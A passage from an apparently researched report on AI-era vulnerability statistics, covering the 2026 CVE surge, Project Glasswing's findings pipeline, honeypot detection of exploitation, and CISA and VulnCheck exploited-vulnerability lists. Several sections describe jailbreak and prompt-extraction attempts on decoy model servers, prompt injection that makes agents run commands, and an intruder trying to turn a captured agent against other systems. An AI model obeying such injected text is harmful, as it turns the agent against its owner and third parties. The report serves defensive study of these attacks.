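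OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for deciding who may give the agent orders. In many cases, that code identified the sender by a field that can change on the platform, so someone else could pass for an approved user. Suwansathit and colleagues found this root cause repeatedly among the 119 advisories for this part of the software.

Developers can block each of these tricks separately, so giving each one its own identifier would be defensible under the CVE Program's test of whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. But if OpenClaw's developers had replaced the text check with a better design after the first report, many of the later advisories would not exist, so the high count partly reflects a decision to patch one trick at a time.

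### The surge of 2026

In 2026, people began to search software of all kinds for vulnerabilities much more intensively. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU, another tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The two totals differ, but both are more than double the 2025 figure.

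*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026) reports that CVE records rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

Several of their results suggest that search effort changed more than the software did:

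- High and critical bugs that had sat in the code for a decade or more turned up far more often. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number was 6 to 11 times the 2025 average. Those bugs had been there all along.
- Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Vendors had always had access to their own code, so better tools are a more natural explanation than better access.
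- Records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations with no earlier credit.

The evidence on old bugs is incomplete because Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of other records. Most of the increase in old bugs also followed the general rise in records. Among records with a known code age, the share of old bugs grew by just 6 to 9 percentage points.

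AI's contribution to the surge is uncertain. According to KIberblick, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told *The Register* that AI-based searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Records that name an AI system as finder made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026. This is a minimum, because 57% of the year's records credit no finder and people who use an AI tool need not mention it. The records are therefore too incomplete to confirm or refute Bressers's estimate, which is an expert's impression.

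Most of this surge concerns ordinary software, so it can lower AI's share of all records. In January 2026 Girnus and colleagues predicted 2,800 to 3,600 AI records for the year and thought that AI's share could exceed 5%. With more than 100,000 records in total, even 3,600 would be less than 3.6%. AI's share could therefore fall even if the number of AI records rises by two thirds, because people are also searching harder for vulnerabilities in other software.

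### From candidate to CVE record in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides unusually detailed figures for the steps between finding a flaw and publishing a record. Besides giving its partners access to a powerful model, the company uses its Claude models to search open-source software and publishes the results on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

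| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE records issued | 230 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The stages are not a strict sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review and warns that these may contain false positives. Maintainers also published 503 GitHub advisories, some for flaws that also have a CVE record, and fixed other flaws without publishing anything.

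Anthropic has one CVE record for every 165 candidate vulnerabilities, mainly because few people are available to check the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had more than 29,000 candidates but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. If Anthropic hired more reviewers, the number of CVE records would probably rise even if the software stayed the same.

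VulnCheck is much more critical of the project. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it points out that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed, compared with 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

The ledger lists 217 fixes while the dashboard lists 629, possibly in part because the ledger reveals a finding's details only after the maintainers' time to fix it has run out. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and agreed with some of it, but found that some rested on a misreading. It also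 noted that the ledger never includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

Low repair rates are also common for reports sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Glasswing reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. For syzbot, an older system that tests the Linux kernel automatically without language models, the figure was 26% within 90 days. Maintainers fixed 94% of the 87 selected reports they received from Google's Big Sleep project. The programmes differ in their targets and in how long maintainers have had to make repairs, so the way of reporting can't explain the whole difference in repair rates.

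VulnCheck makes a stronger point when it questions how many of the findings are vulnerabilities. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that maintainers will not fix, for example because the code is normally unreachable. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

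Maintainers also rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Maintainers may have their own reasons to play flaws down, but a count of "critical vulnerabilities found by AI" depends on who does the rating.

The number of records per flaw varies here too. At least four findings on the dashboard have two CVE identifiers each, including one in the remote desktop program FreeRDP. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, almost twice as many as the dashboard does, because it also searches advisories and Linux kernel changes for credits to the company.

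### Have attacks kept pace?

AI-assisted discovery has added many vulnerability records, but few of those vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined his list of Anthropic's discoveries with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation for 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. By November, the figure for Anthropic's discoveries alone was two out of 442.

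The 1.3% and the overall rate of 1.4% measure different things, although Garrity considers them roughly equal. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed group, 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws. The overall rate divides all the flaws newly listed as exploited, many of them old, by the CVE records published in the same six months. Of the roughly 35,000 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, about 200 (0.6%) were on VulnCheck's list within 31 days. Compared with that rate, attackers may have used AI-found flaws somewhat more often than others, perhaps because AI searches concentrate on popular software or because some of the 1,061 had been public for longer. With only 14 cases, chance alone could put the true rate between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

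To find out whether attacks now come sooner after disclosure, Lbath and colleagues examined the flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. Each year from 2022 to 2026, the median time from record to listing was two to five days, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of the flaws on or before the day their record appeared, with no trend in either figure.

This is good evidence against a dramatic change up to the summer of 2026, but the 2026 figures only cover records published up to mid-July, before the busiest months of the surge. The figures also depend on when CISA had its evidence, which may be later than the first attack. And because the study only covers flaws listed within 90 days, it could miss an increase in attacks on older ones.

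VulnCheck's broader list gives mixed evidence of an acceleration. The median time from publication to listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but that median covers flaws of every age, so it moves whenever VulnCheck adds more or fewer old ones. The number of flaws listed within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200 compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

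Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. They offer two explanations for the overall pattern. Defenders may have kept up with the extra findings. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or their use of it may not show up in the lists of exploited flaws. The public records don't show which explanation is right.

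### What the people who handle the reports say

At the CVE Program's online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list of names does not mean that the situation is out of control. He said that part of the growth comes from the larger number of organisations that can now issue identifiers. His colleague Ben Edwards added that people still have to review and coordinate findings before they become CVE records.

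Many participants nonetheless described a system under strain. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, though a minority had noticed no meaningful change. According to the summary of their survey answers, the main bottleneck was triage, the work of deciding which reports are real and urgent. The summary also mentions burnout repeatedly. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and people receiving large numbers of reports were probably more likely to attend.

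Overload can lower or raise the count. Backlogs delay or prevent records. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies sometimes find a flaw themselves and then receive outside reports of it months later, which adds work but no new vulnerability. But tired maintainers may accept reports they should reject. GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes Madison Ficorilli of GitHub as saying that flawed AI-written reports have become so convincing that it may be easier to fix the supposed problem. Some of those fixes presumably lead to CVE records for flaws that never mattered.

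### What counts are good for

The number of records directly measures work for the people who have to patch software. For each new record for a product they use, they have to check whether they have the affected version, decide how urgent the flaw is and perhaps install an update. If the number of records doubles, so does much of this work, even if attackers exploit none of the new flaws. A company choosing an agent framework could reasonably use OpenClaw's 470 advisories to estimate how often it would need to update.

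The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is a poor guide to what to patch first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how its failure would affect the business. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One instead favoured automatic fixes and frequent releases, because engineers can spend more time arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them.

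CVE records also show which mistakes developers keep making. Among the 664 AI records with a weakness type in the data from Girnus and colleagues, the most common were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code (62 records), code injection (45) and unsafe loading of data such as pickle files (38). More than 60% of the flaws in MCP servers involved injected commands. These are old, well-understood mistakes, and developers could avoid many of them with established methods.

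Only about one in nine of the AI records had a weakness type, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Search effort also affects it, since researchers find the kinds of flaws they know how to look for. But even a rough ranking is enough to show a developer building an MCP server that commands from outside deserve the most attention. In OpenClaw's case, the long series of bypasses was useful because it pointed to a design problem that small patches would not fix.

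Counts can help test whether a defence works, if researchers compare like with like. The share of memory errors among Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, after Google began writing more of Android's new code in programming languages that prevent most such errors. Lbath and colleagues rate this as strong evidence for using these languages. A share is less sensitive than a raw total to changes in overall search effort, because harder searching tends to turn up more flaws of every type.

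## How is exploitation in the wild detected?

Researchers learn about attacks on AI software from decoys, network sensors, firewalls, monitoring software on real machines, investigations of break-ins and, occasionally, an attacker's server left open. Each source provides evidence of a different part of an attack, and the detection tools record attacks only where somebody has installed them.

### Six instruments

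| Instrument | What it records | Strongest evidence it usually gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy systems | Visitors' requests and, on real installations, what intruders do afterwards | A successful attack on a decoy | Attacks aimed at a chosen victim, and software nobody has set up as a decoy |
| Network sensors and shared block lists | Addresses that scan or attack, and often their requests | An attempted attack | Whether the attack worked |
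| Web application firewalls | Requests to protected websites | An attempted attack on a real organisation | Unprotected servers, and attacks that match no rule |
| Endpoint and cloud monitoring | Programs, file access, logins and connections on real machines | A successful attack on a real victim | Often, how the intruder got in |
| Incident response | Logs, disks and bills after a suspected break-in | A victim's measurable loss | Victims who never notice or never ask for help |
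| Attackers' open servers | Tools, target lists and stolen data | A successful attack on a real victim | Attackers who secure their servers |

Decoys range from imitations to complete installations. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built an imitation of the model server Ollama with no model behind it. Four copies ran for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for the server's version or its models. Other requests were attempts to read password files, install mining software or make the server contact machines on its internal network. The decoys could not run an attacker's code, so the study recorded only attempts.

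Researchers can also plant decoys that detect attempts to use stolen data after the theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoys that contain fake cloud credentials. If someone copies a credential and tries it on Amazon's cloud, the researchers get an alert. The alert shows that the thief meant to use the credential, which a record of the theft alone does not show.

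Network sensors detect attacks more widely but in less detail. The sensor company GreyNoise found that two IP addresses probing its Ollama decoys had also tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities elsewhere. CrowdSec's users share the IP addresses that attack them and receive a common block list in return. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, collects attack traffic and warns the owners of affected networks. According to Garrity, CrowdSec was the first to report exploitation of 64 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, and Shadowserver was the first for 57.

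A web application firewall checks requests to a website and blocks those that match its rules. A blocked request is evidence that somebody attacked a real organisation, but the block prevents anyone from learning whether the attack would have worked. Many AI tools have no such protection. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that workflow builders are often on public addresses because someone needed to show a demo, and that nobody is responsible for patching them.

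Monitoring software on a real machine can detect an intrusion without identifying the vulnerability used. Sysdig, a cloud security company, sells such software, and its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes rules that raise an alert when a program reads password files, downloads and immediately runs a script, or contacts a known attack server. Because these rules do not depend on a particular vulnerability, they work on zero-day attacks. However, an alert does not identify the flaw, since attacks on several different Langflow vulnerabilities would trigger the same rules.

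A breach of an AI system may not involve a software flaw. Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, used cloud records to reconstruct a breach that involved no CVE, in which a malicious software package stole identity credentials from a system running a model. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an attacker who guessed the password for remote access to a cloud machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner. The machine ran the gateway LiteLLM, so a count of compromised LiteLLM servers would include it, although LiteLLM had nothing to do with the break-in.

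Incident response is the best way to connect an intrusion with a loss, because investigators can compare logs with bills and interview the people affected. But they usually arrive late and have to infer part of what happened. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions on a LiteLLM gateway and two other products, RAGFlow and Kestra. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft had high confidence that the attackers "likely exploited" a chain of flaws in the LiteLLM case. This expert judgement may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a recording of the attack.

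Attackers' own configuration mistakes can also expose their activity. Securitricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) summarises an analysis of servers that an Iranian espionage group had left open, which revealed the group's reconnaissance methods, the vulnerabilities it exploited, its control software and its targets in several countries. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a smaller accident, in which an attacker routed a coding agent's session through one of the company's decoys, exposing a program for finding open LiteLLM gateways and the program's results. Such finds depend on luck and careless attackers, so they are not a representative sample of all attacks.

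### Matching traffic to one CVE

A sensor records requests, which rarely come with a reliable CVE identifier attached. Somebody has to work out what an attack on a particular flaw looks like. For the file-writing flaw in Larkserve, the invented model server, the process would be:

1. A sensor stores a request, including its time, its source address, the function it called and the data it contained.
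2. An analyst studies the advisory, the patch or a published exploit to find out what any working attack must contain. Here it is a call to the download function with a model name that leads out of the intended folder.
3. She turns this into a detection signature, a rule that software can check automatically. It has to cover disguised versions of the name as well.
4. She tests the signature on a working exploit, on ordinary downloads and on attacks against other Larkserve flaws. It should match only the exploit.
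5. Software checks new requests against the signature, as well as any old traffic the owner has kept, and labels each match with the CVE identifier.
6. If the decoy runs the real Larkserve, she checks whether a file appeared in the wrong place. If so, the attack succeeded.

An attacker's request is hard to spot in a long log without a signature that matches it. Analysts mostly write signatures for flaws they already know about, so attacks on undisclosed flaws are easy to miss. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* warns that attackers of open-source AI software often start when a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE identifier.

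Even a good signature cannot establish who sent a request or why, because a criminal and a researcher using the same scanner would produce the same matches. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise recorded a campaign that tried to make its Ollama decoys connect to outside servers. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggested a shared tool, probably the free vulnerability scanner Nuclei. GreyNoise concluded that the senders were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", who find flaws for rewards.

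False labels and broken exploits cause other errors. Elzer and colleagues recorded a sender who put CVE identifiers into made-up model names. Some of the identifiers did not exist or were unrelated to the attack, so an analyst who trusted them would record attacks on the wrong flaws. A signature can also match an exploit that has the right general form but contains a mistake that stops it from working, and an imitation server cannot reveal that mistake.

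Near-identical flaws are hard to tell apart. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts to steal credentials through a flaw in LiteLLM's connection-test function. The flaw bypassed an earlier fix for CVE-2024-6587, so a signature for the old flaw might match attacks on the new one. Langflow's CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0769 are also easy to confuse, because they have neighbouring identifiers and both let attackers run code. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on CVE-2026-0769 in June, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 in September. If an analyst confuses two such flaws, the number of exploited vulnerabilities can be wrong even when the number of attacks is right.

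For some flaws, an attack looks like ordinary use. Ollama's lack of a login has its own identifier, CVE-2025-63389, and a stranger exploits it by using the server. A strict signature would therefore match nearly every request that Elzer and colleagues received. In a less extreme case, Wiz cites requests with one-character tokens as evidence of attacks on a LiteLLM flaw that made part of the gateway accept any access token. But the example it published is only a request for a list of models, in a format that many model servers share. The sender may have known about the flaw or may have been trying a junk token on every server they found.

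### Two intrusions on Langflow decoys

Real installations avoid some of these problems because researchers can watch what an intruder does next. Reiter and colleagues published dated timelines of the two intrusions they watched on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys in 2026.

VulnCheck put one decoy online on 12 May, with automatic login switched on. On 20 May an intruder used CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in file uploads, to gain control of the machine. Over the next nine days they installed a program for collecting credentials, tools for relaying traffic and SimpleHelp, a remote-access program. On 29 May they added a task that would restart one of their programs every hour. The credential collector ran for about 20 seconds the following day and sent its results to an outside server. When VulnCheck investigated on 8 June, the machine was connected to a chat server from which the intruder could send it commands.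 Reiter and colleagues think the intruder probably wanted to use the credentials to get further into a company's systems.

The public learned of this in stages. On 9 June, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that attackers had used CVE-2026-5027 to write "what appear to be test files", according to The Stack. She may have been describing a different decoy, or the company may not have finished its analysis. Either way, someone who read only her statement could have concluded that attackers were still testing the exploit, although one had already used it to steal credentials.

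The other intruder wanted computing power. They got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that Langflow's developers had patched more than a year earlier, and left a file to mark the machine as taken. They returned in May to install relay tools and began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May. On 10 June they switched off the audit log. On 23 June they exploited CVE-2026-0769 to install another program, and over the next two days they scanned for new targets and connected from the decoy to another machine.

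The published timeline has no events between 10 and 23 June. The intruder may have been inactive, or their activity may be absent from the timeline because the audit log is missing. Reiter and colleagues treat the whole sequence as the work of one attacker, although more than one could easily have broken into an unpatched server in two months.

If VulnCheck had recorded only incoming requests, it would have known which flaws the intruders used but little about what they wanted. The second case counts as two exploited vulnerabilities but only one compromised machine. However, an intruder can use a real decoy to attack other people. Elzer and colleagues chose an imitation partly to avoid losing control of the machine.

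### Attacks within 20 hours of an advisory

Langflow's maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The flaw let anyone run code on an exposed server without logging in. Within hours, Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers on several cloud providers, and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day. GitHub had no public exploit at the time. Sysdig concluded that attackers had built their own from the advisory, which named the vulnerable function and explained the mistake.

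In the earliest requests, four addresses sent the same short command, which only asked the server to report the account it was running under. The requests carried the name of the Nuclei scanner. Sysdig calls the senders attackers, although they behaved much like the people GreyNoise took for researchers. Two other addresses were clearly hostile, since they searched for files containing passwords, tried to download more software and copied settings that would normally include API keys. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* reports that the first theft of sensitive data came shortly before the 25-hour mark. Measuring to the theft instead of the first request would add only about five hours to the headline figure.

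Probably only a few people were involved. Sysdig recorded six source addresses in the first 48 hours, but it thinks one operator probably controlled the four scanning addresses and another probably controlled the other two.

The first attack came at most twenty hours after the advisory, but an earlier one may have hit a server that Sysdig wasn't watching. Sysdig set up its decoys after the advisory, so they could not have recorded a zero-day attack before it.

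Sysdig presents the Langflow case as part of a general collapse in the time between disclosure and attack, citing the Zero Day Clock, a project that puts the median at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found no such acceleration between 2022 and 2026 among flaws that CISA listed as exploited soon after disclosure. The Langflow case can't settle whether attacks are getting faster, because fast attacks are more likely to become news than slow ones. But it shows that a company that takes a week to patch an exposed server may be too late.

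### What 15,000 successful attacks mean

The 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys show that somebody is using the exploits in bulk, but Reiter and colleagues don't report how many attackers or decoys were involved. The total could come from 15,000 attackers who each broke in once, or from one automated program that broke into the same few machines every ten minutes.

A few addresses often send much of the traffic that decoys receive. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" over about four months, and two addresses produced 88% of them (80,469) in eleven days. These two addresses mostly sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which models would respond. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, a single address sent 63,690 requests to one type of decoy, more than a fifth of all requests to the four machines.

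Automated attackers may also inflate the numbers by failing to avoid decoys. ai.rud.is (2026) summarises research in which AI systems attacked networks containing decoys. When an AI had noted that something looked suspicious, it still went ahead in about 73% of cases. A human who recognises a decoy has good reason to leave. If attackers hand more of their work to AI agents, successful attacks on decoys could therefore rise faster than attacks on real servers.

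Decoys give good evidence about the danger to an exposed server. An intruder got into VulnCheck's decoy eight days after it went online. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that the first malicious request reached his company's 14 decoys within five hours. An owner who leaves a vulnerable Langflow server open to the internet should expect an attack. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would also need to know how many such servers exist, how long they stay vulnerable and how many contain anything worth stealing.

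### Do more sightings mean more attacks?

VulnCheck knew of one exploited Langflow vulnerability before 2026 and twelve by mid-August. It also set up its Langflow decoys in 2026, so the increase could have come from better detection rather than more attacks.

The decoys cannot directly explain most of it. They recorded successful attacks on three of the twelve flaws, and VulnCheck had already listed one of those three, CVE-2025-3248, in 2025. Assuming that the evidence for the other nine flaws came from elsewhere, the total would have reached at least ten without the decoys.

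But other companies were watching Langflow. Sysdig set up decoys specifically for CVE-2026-33017, and Wiz had Langflow among the products on its own network. The supply of known flaws also grew. Nine of the eleven additions have 2026 identifiers, so attackers may have switched to new flaws without attacking more servers. One addition has a 2024 identifier but was not added to the list until August 2026. Either attackers had recently become interested in it or someone had started looking for attacks on it.

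The evidence for CVE-2025-3248 is stronger because several organisations found attacks on it independently. The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025) reports attempts on decoys run by the SANS Technology Institute. It also reports that Trend Micro found attackers using the flaw to install Flodrix, a program that adds the machine to a network of hijacked computers. Akamai later found attackers using the flaw to install a version of Gafgyt, an older program of the same kind. Attackers clearly exploited Langflow before VulnCheck set up its decoys. This makes a real increase plausible, but the count of exploited flaws can't measure its size.

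Suppose a company runs 5 decoys in January and 50 in December. Each decoy records 100 attacks in January and 80 in December. The company's total rises from 500 to 4,000, while attacks per decoy fall by a fifth. A fair comparison needs the same decoys, with the same software and signatures, over the whole period.

A decoy's design and location can greatly affect how many requests it receives. Elzer and colleagues put a simple decoy and a more responsive one on each of two networks, a cloud company's and a university's. The two simple decoys received 203,303 requests and the two responsive ones 87,584, even though about the same number of addresses contacted each type. The decoys at the cloud company received 3.3 times as many requests as those at the university. Counting attackers instead of requests would reduce the effect of a few very persistent machines, but this is difficult when attackers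 use many addresses.

Where organisations place their sensors also affects which products appear to be under attack. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect WordPress websites, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws. Website management systems such as WordPress made up a third of the list. Garrity links an earlier jump in exploited flaws to when companies like these began assigning many more CVE identifiers to WordPress plugins. WordPress sites are popular targets, but they are also monitored unusually closely.

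Fewer specialists guard AI software, so detecting attacks on it depends more on VulnCheck's own decoys. The decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 exploited AI flaws VulnCheck had identified (36%), compared with 12% of all the exploited flaws on its list for the half-year. If VulnCheck moved its decoys to other products, attacks on AI software could appear to decline.

### What decoys rarely catch

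A typical decoy is left on the internet for strangers to find, so it attracts attacks that need only an address and a few requests. Decoys work well for Langflow because, as Sherlock points out, it comes with its login switched off. Exploitation of a flaw that requires an account is harder to observe, because the attacker first has to steal a password and a decoy has no employees with passwords to steal. Attackers who want a particular company's data have no reason to visit a decoy.

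Decoy servers that wait for connections are poorly suited to detecting attacks on desktop agents. A coding assistant on a laptop usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections, but an attacker can reach it through a web page, email or software package that the agent reads while working for its owner. To catch such an attack, a decoy would have to act like a user, giving its agent plausible tasks and sending it to places where attackers have left hostile text. GreyNoise, Lenhard, and Elzer and colleagues instead set up model servers and waited for attackers to connect.

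Their data on prompts has the same limitation. Only about 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's study sent requests for a model to generate anything. Jailbreaks and attempts to extract the model's instructions made up 1.8% of requests and came from 32 addresses. Elzer and colleagues found no indirect prompt injection, but their decoy had no model and fetched no pages, so this is not evidence that indirect injection is rare. They also describe HIVE-AI, another academic project, which imitated five AI services and collected 16,682 attack requests in 20 days but focused on analysing the requests safely.

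Wiz came closer to catching prompt injection, using decoys that ran agent software such as LangChain and Flowise. It believes attackers sent prompts telling an agent to run a command that would contact an outside server, which would confirm that the agent had run it. Some successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts. It inferred them from records of the programs that ran on the machine and published a reconstruction of a probable prompt. An ordinary flaw that lets strangers run code could leave similar traces, so those records alone don't establish that a prompt caused the attack.

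A decoy that runs a working agent and records everything the agent reads and does could provide better evidence. Sekoia put a Flowise server with an AI agent online and described an attacker who stole its credentials, then tried to use the agent to help attack other systems. This shows what one intruder wanted from an agent they had already reached, but not how often hostile web pages take over agents on people's laptops.

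### Who owns the sensors

Most of these organisations sell security products. Zenity turns its decoy findings into detection rules for its customers, Lenhard's company Vectoral uses its decoys to improve a fraud-detection service, and Sysdig's report on Langflow recommends monitoring of the kind Sysdig sells. These companies have good reasons to collect accurate data, since bad rules would annoy their customers. But they also have reasons to publish the most alarming cases, and they rarely write about decoys that catch nothing interesting.

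Some commercial reports avoid alarmism. GreyNoise said that one of its two campaigns probably came from researchers, and Lenhard called his main conclusion "nothing groundbreaking". Sysdig published the times and source addresses of the attacks, which other sensor owners can compare with their own logs. Elzer and colleagues released their decoy's code and a dataset with disguised addresses, so anyone who doubts their labels can relabel the requests.

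## How does a sighting become a listed known exploited vulnerability?

An organisation that keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities adds a flaw when the evidence of a sighted attack meets its own rules. CISA keeps its list to get federal agencies to patch, while VulnCheck keeps a broader one to collect evidence of exploitation quickly. A flaw can therefore be on one list and not the other for months. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed twelve exploited flaws in Langflow, and CISA had listed six of them.

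### What CISA requires

CISA lists a vulnerability under three published criteria. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence of active exploitation, and affected organisations must have a clear action to take. Active exploitation includes failed attempts, so an attack on a decoy counts. CISA does not consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

The remedy is usually an update from the vendor. If the vendor no longer supports the product, CISA can tell agencies to remove it from their networks. Beardsley, who was responsible for the catalogue as a CISA section chief, explains in his paper *KEVology* how this criterion keeps out some flaws that attackers certainly use. For example, in January 2026 the list still lacked CVE-2022-21894, the Windows flaw associated with the BlackLotus malware. Protecting a machine against it takes some expertise, and CISA could not realistically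 order the government to stop using Windows.

Beardsley also says the flaw must matter to US federal civilian interests, a fourth condition that is missing from CISA's page of criteria. He interprets those interests broadly, to include critical infrastructure, technologies commonly built into federal systems and sometimes the systems of allied governments. But a flaw in an obscure product could meet all three published criteria and still stay off the list.

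Most of CISA's evidence comes from other organisations, such as security vendors, incident responders and infrastructure operators. The agency also buys threat intelligence that includes detections from decoys, according to SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. Beardsley writes that confidential government observations contribute to a decision in rare cases. SecurityWeek noticed that some listed flaws had no public reports of malicious use. CISA confirmed to SecurityWeek that attackers had exploited every flaw on the list, but outsiders have to rely on the agency's word for the flaws without public reports.

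SC Magazine also reports that CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence. Beardsley notes that CISA's analysts first have to corroborate the exploitation. The 24 hours presumably start once they have done so, which may be long after someone else has published a report.

### Directive 26-04

CISA created the catalogue in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that gave federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing every listed flaw. The standard deadline was 21 days. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that it revoked BOD 22-01 and another directive on internet-accessible systems.

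A listing is now one of four factors that determine an agency's deadline for fixing a flaw. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the others: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. If a listed flaw allows a fully automated attack that gives total control of an exposed system, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check for signs of an earlier break-in, which is called "forensic triage". Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade.

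An exposed Langflow server with a flaw that lets strangers run code would normally meet the other three conditions, so the three-day deadline depends on whether CISA lists the flaw. CISA's guidance also sets response times that start at listing. Agencies should decide within two hours whether the flaw needs the most urgent treatment, collect evidence and patch within a day, and produce a triage report within three days.

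A late listing delays the response. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The firm also calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt them.

The triage requirement may eventually help measure exploitation. If agencies check every exposed system with a listed flaw and report the results, CISA could learn what share of those systems attackers had entered, a figure the catalogue doesn't include.

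### What VulnCheck requires

VulnCheck has fewer requirements for listing a flaw. Its *Coverage Criteria* admits any vulnerability that somebody has publicly reported as exploited in the wild or that VulnCheck's own decoys have detected. It doesn't matter whether a patch exists, the vendor still supports the product or the US government uses it. If an exploited flaw has no CVE identifier, VulnCheck asks the responsible vendor for one or assigns one itself.

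In May 2025 VulnCheck advertised that its list was 173% larger than CISA's and added vulnerabilities 27 days sooner on average. The company sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from having the larger and faster list, but Beardsley, who has no obvious reason to favor it, agrees that VulnCheck's list is often quicker and covers more.

The length of VulnCheck's list also depends on where the company looks. When it began using public evidence from CrowdSec, it added more than 70 flaws for which it previously had no evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck also goes through Shadowserver's data every day and creates CVE records for exploited flaws that lack them. Many of these are old, unpatched flaws in widely used products, often from Chinese manufacturers.

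In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added. Garrity gives figures for the six most productive:

| First to report | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Patchstack | 70 |
| CrowdSec | 64 |
| Shadowserver | 57 |
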